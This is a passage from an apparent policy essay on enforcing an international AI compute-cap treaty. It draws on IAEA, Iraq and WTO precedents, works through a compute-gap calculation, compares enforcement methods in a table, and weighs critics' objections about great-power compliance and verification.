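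The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets its Board report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board can do this without proving that anyone built a bomb or even broke a rule. It used this clause against North Korea in 1993, alongside its finding of noncompliance.

An AI treaty could make the test numerical. Suppose each government had to account for all computing at its large data centres, apart from a gap of up to 10% of the cap, or 0.1 × 10^27 FLOP. In the data-centre case, logs for 20 of the 120 days are missing. With the treaty fixing chip efficiency at 40%, the unexplained computing is:

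300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 20 × 86,400 ≈ 0.21 × 10^27 FLOP

The gap in the logs is twice the permitted limit. The secretariat could report that it was unable to verify compliance, without deciding whether the company trained one model or two, and the treaty could require a pause until the missing logs were provided. This milder verdict would also give the accused government less reason to leave the treaty. But it would not help if the logs were complete, because the dispute would again be about how to count the models.

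The wording proved dangerous in Iraq. UN inspectors listed large quantities of chemical and biological weapons as "unaccounted for", and the American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence that the weapons existed. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors in 2003, warned the Security Council not to draw that conclusion, but the invasion went ahead. Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and a state can't always prove its innocence, particularly years later.

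An AI treaty could reduce the risk by requiring companies to preserve specified records from the start, so that no government has to reconstruct them. The secretariat should also say whether the gap arose because the state refused to cooperate or because the secretariat's own equipment was faulty. If the equipment was faulty, the secretariat should repair it and not treat the gap as a reason to suspect the state.

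### Which methods suit AI?

The table compares the methods if the suspect is the United States or China. Its entries are inferences from the cases above.

| Method | Speed | Secrecy | Fairness to other states | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision without a label | Slow, unless members prepare it before a deadline | Members see reports | They can vote, but may not get the same leniency | The violator keeps its model while it follows the plan |
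| Self-reporting and help | Fast if the state confesses early | Members see the data | Good if every state can use it | A government that wants the model has no reason to confess |
| Two-party commission | Days to years, depending on both sides | Very high | Poor, since others learn only what the two disclose | The rivals excuse each other or reach a deadlock |
| National verdict | Potentially days | The accuser protects its sources | Poor, since others must choose a side | Retaliation over a mistaken accusation |
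| "Unable to verify" | As fast as the deadline for records | Can reveal the gap without the contents | Good if one numerical test applies to all | Others treat missing records as proof of guilt |

The last method looks the most useful for contested cases, and a two-party commission would be a sensible step before it. If a gap appeared in China's records, American and Chinese officials could have a week to explain it privately, with the secretariat attending and keeping a record. If the gap remained, the secretariat would tell all members and the pause would begin. Other governments would know that a problem existed without seeing model weights or military secrets.

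Independent American and Chinese verification would leave violations to the two rivals alone, which is risky even when they are on good terms. Each may ignore a training run by the other that is 24% over the cap in return for the same favour. Everyone else would then face the risk from two larger models without knowing that the cap had failed.

### Would great powers accept the limit at all?

A more basic objection is that great powers won't give up something they badly want, however tactfully other states handle violations. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They see a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, which is to stop other countries from getting the technology and to agree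 on norms for its use.

Their claim fits most of the cases here. The United States and Russia had nuclear and conventional weapons to replace their chemical ones, and factories could use other chemicals instead of CFCs. Under the ABM Treaty, both sides could rely on the threat of retaliation instead of missile defences. Good substitutes make it easier to correct a violation as well as to sign a treaty, so these quiet successes may be weak evidence about AI.

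Under a compute cap, developers could still improve their algorithms or let a finished model use more computing on each answer. Those substitutes would make the cap easier for both governments to accept, but they would also let AI become more powerful without a violation. If negotiators restricted them too, the objection would apply in full. However, the objection is based on a small number of technologies, and leaders who feared losing control of an AI system might value that system less than an ordinary weapon.

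Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and because no inspection can limit computing time or talent.

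Their view of compliance is too one-sided. China carried out most of the WTO rulings against it, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons almost six years after Russia did. Their objection about verification is strong for hidden sites and for rules on how states use AI, but weaker for a cap on training in large declared data centres. Their worry about unequal enforcement is harder to dismiss. If a private commission kept a Chinese violation secret while American companies faced prosecution at home for a similar one, Congress would have good reason to object. A US president would probably need to promise the Senate that unresolved cases would become public.
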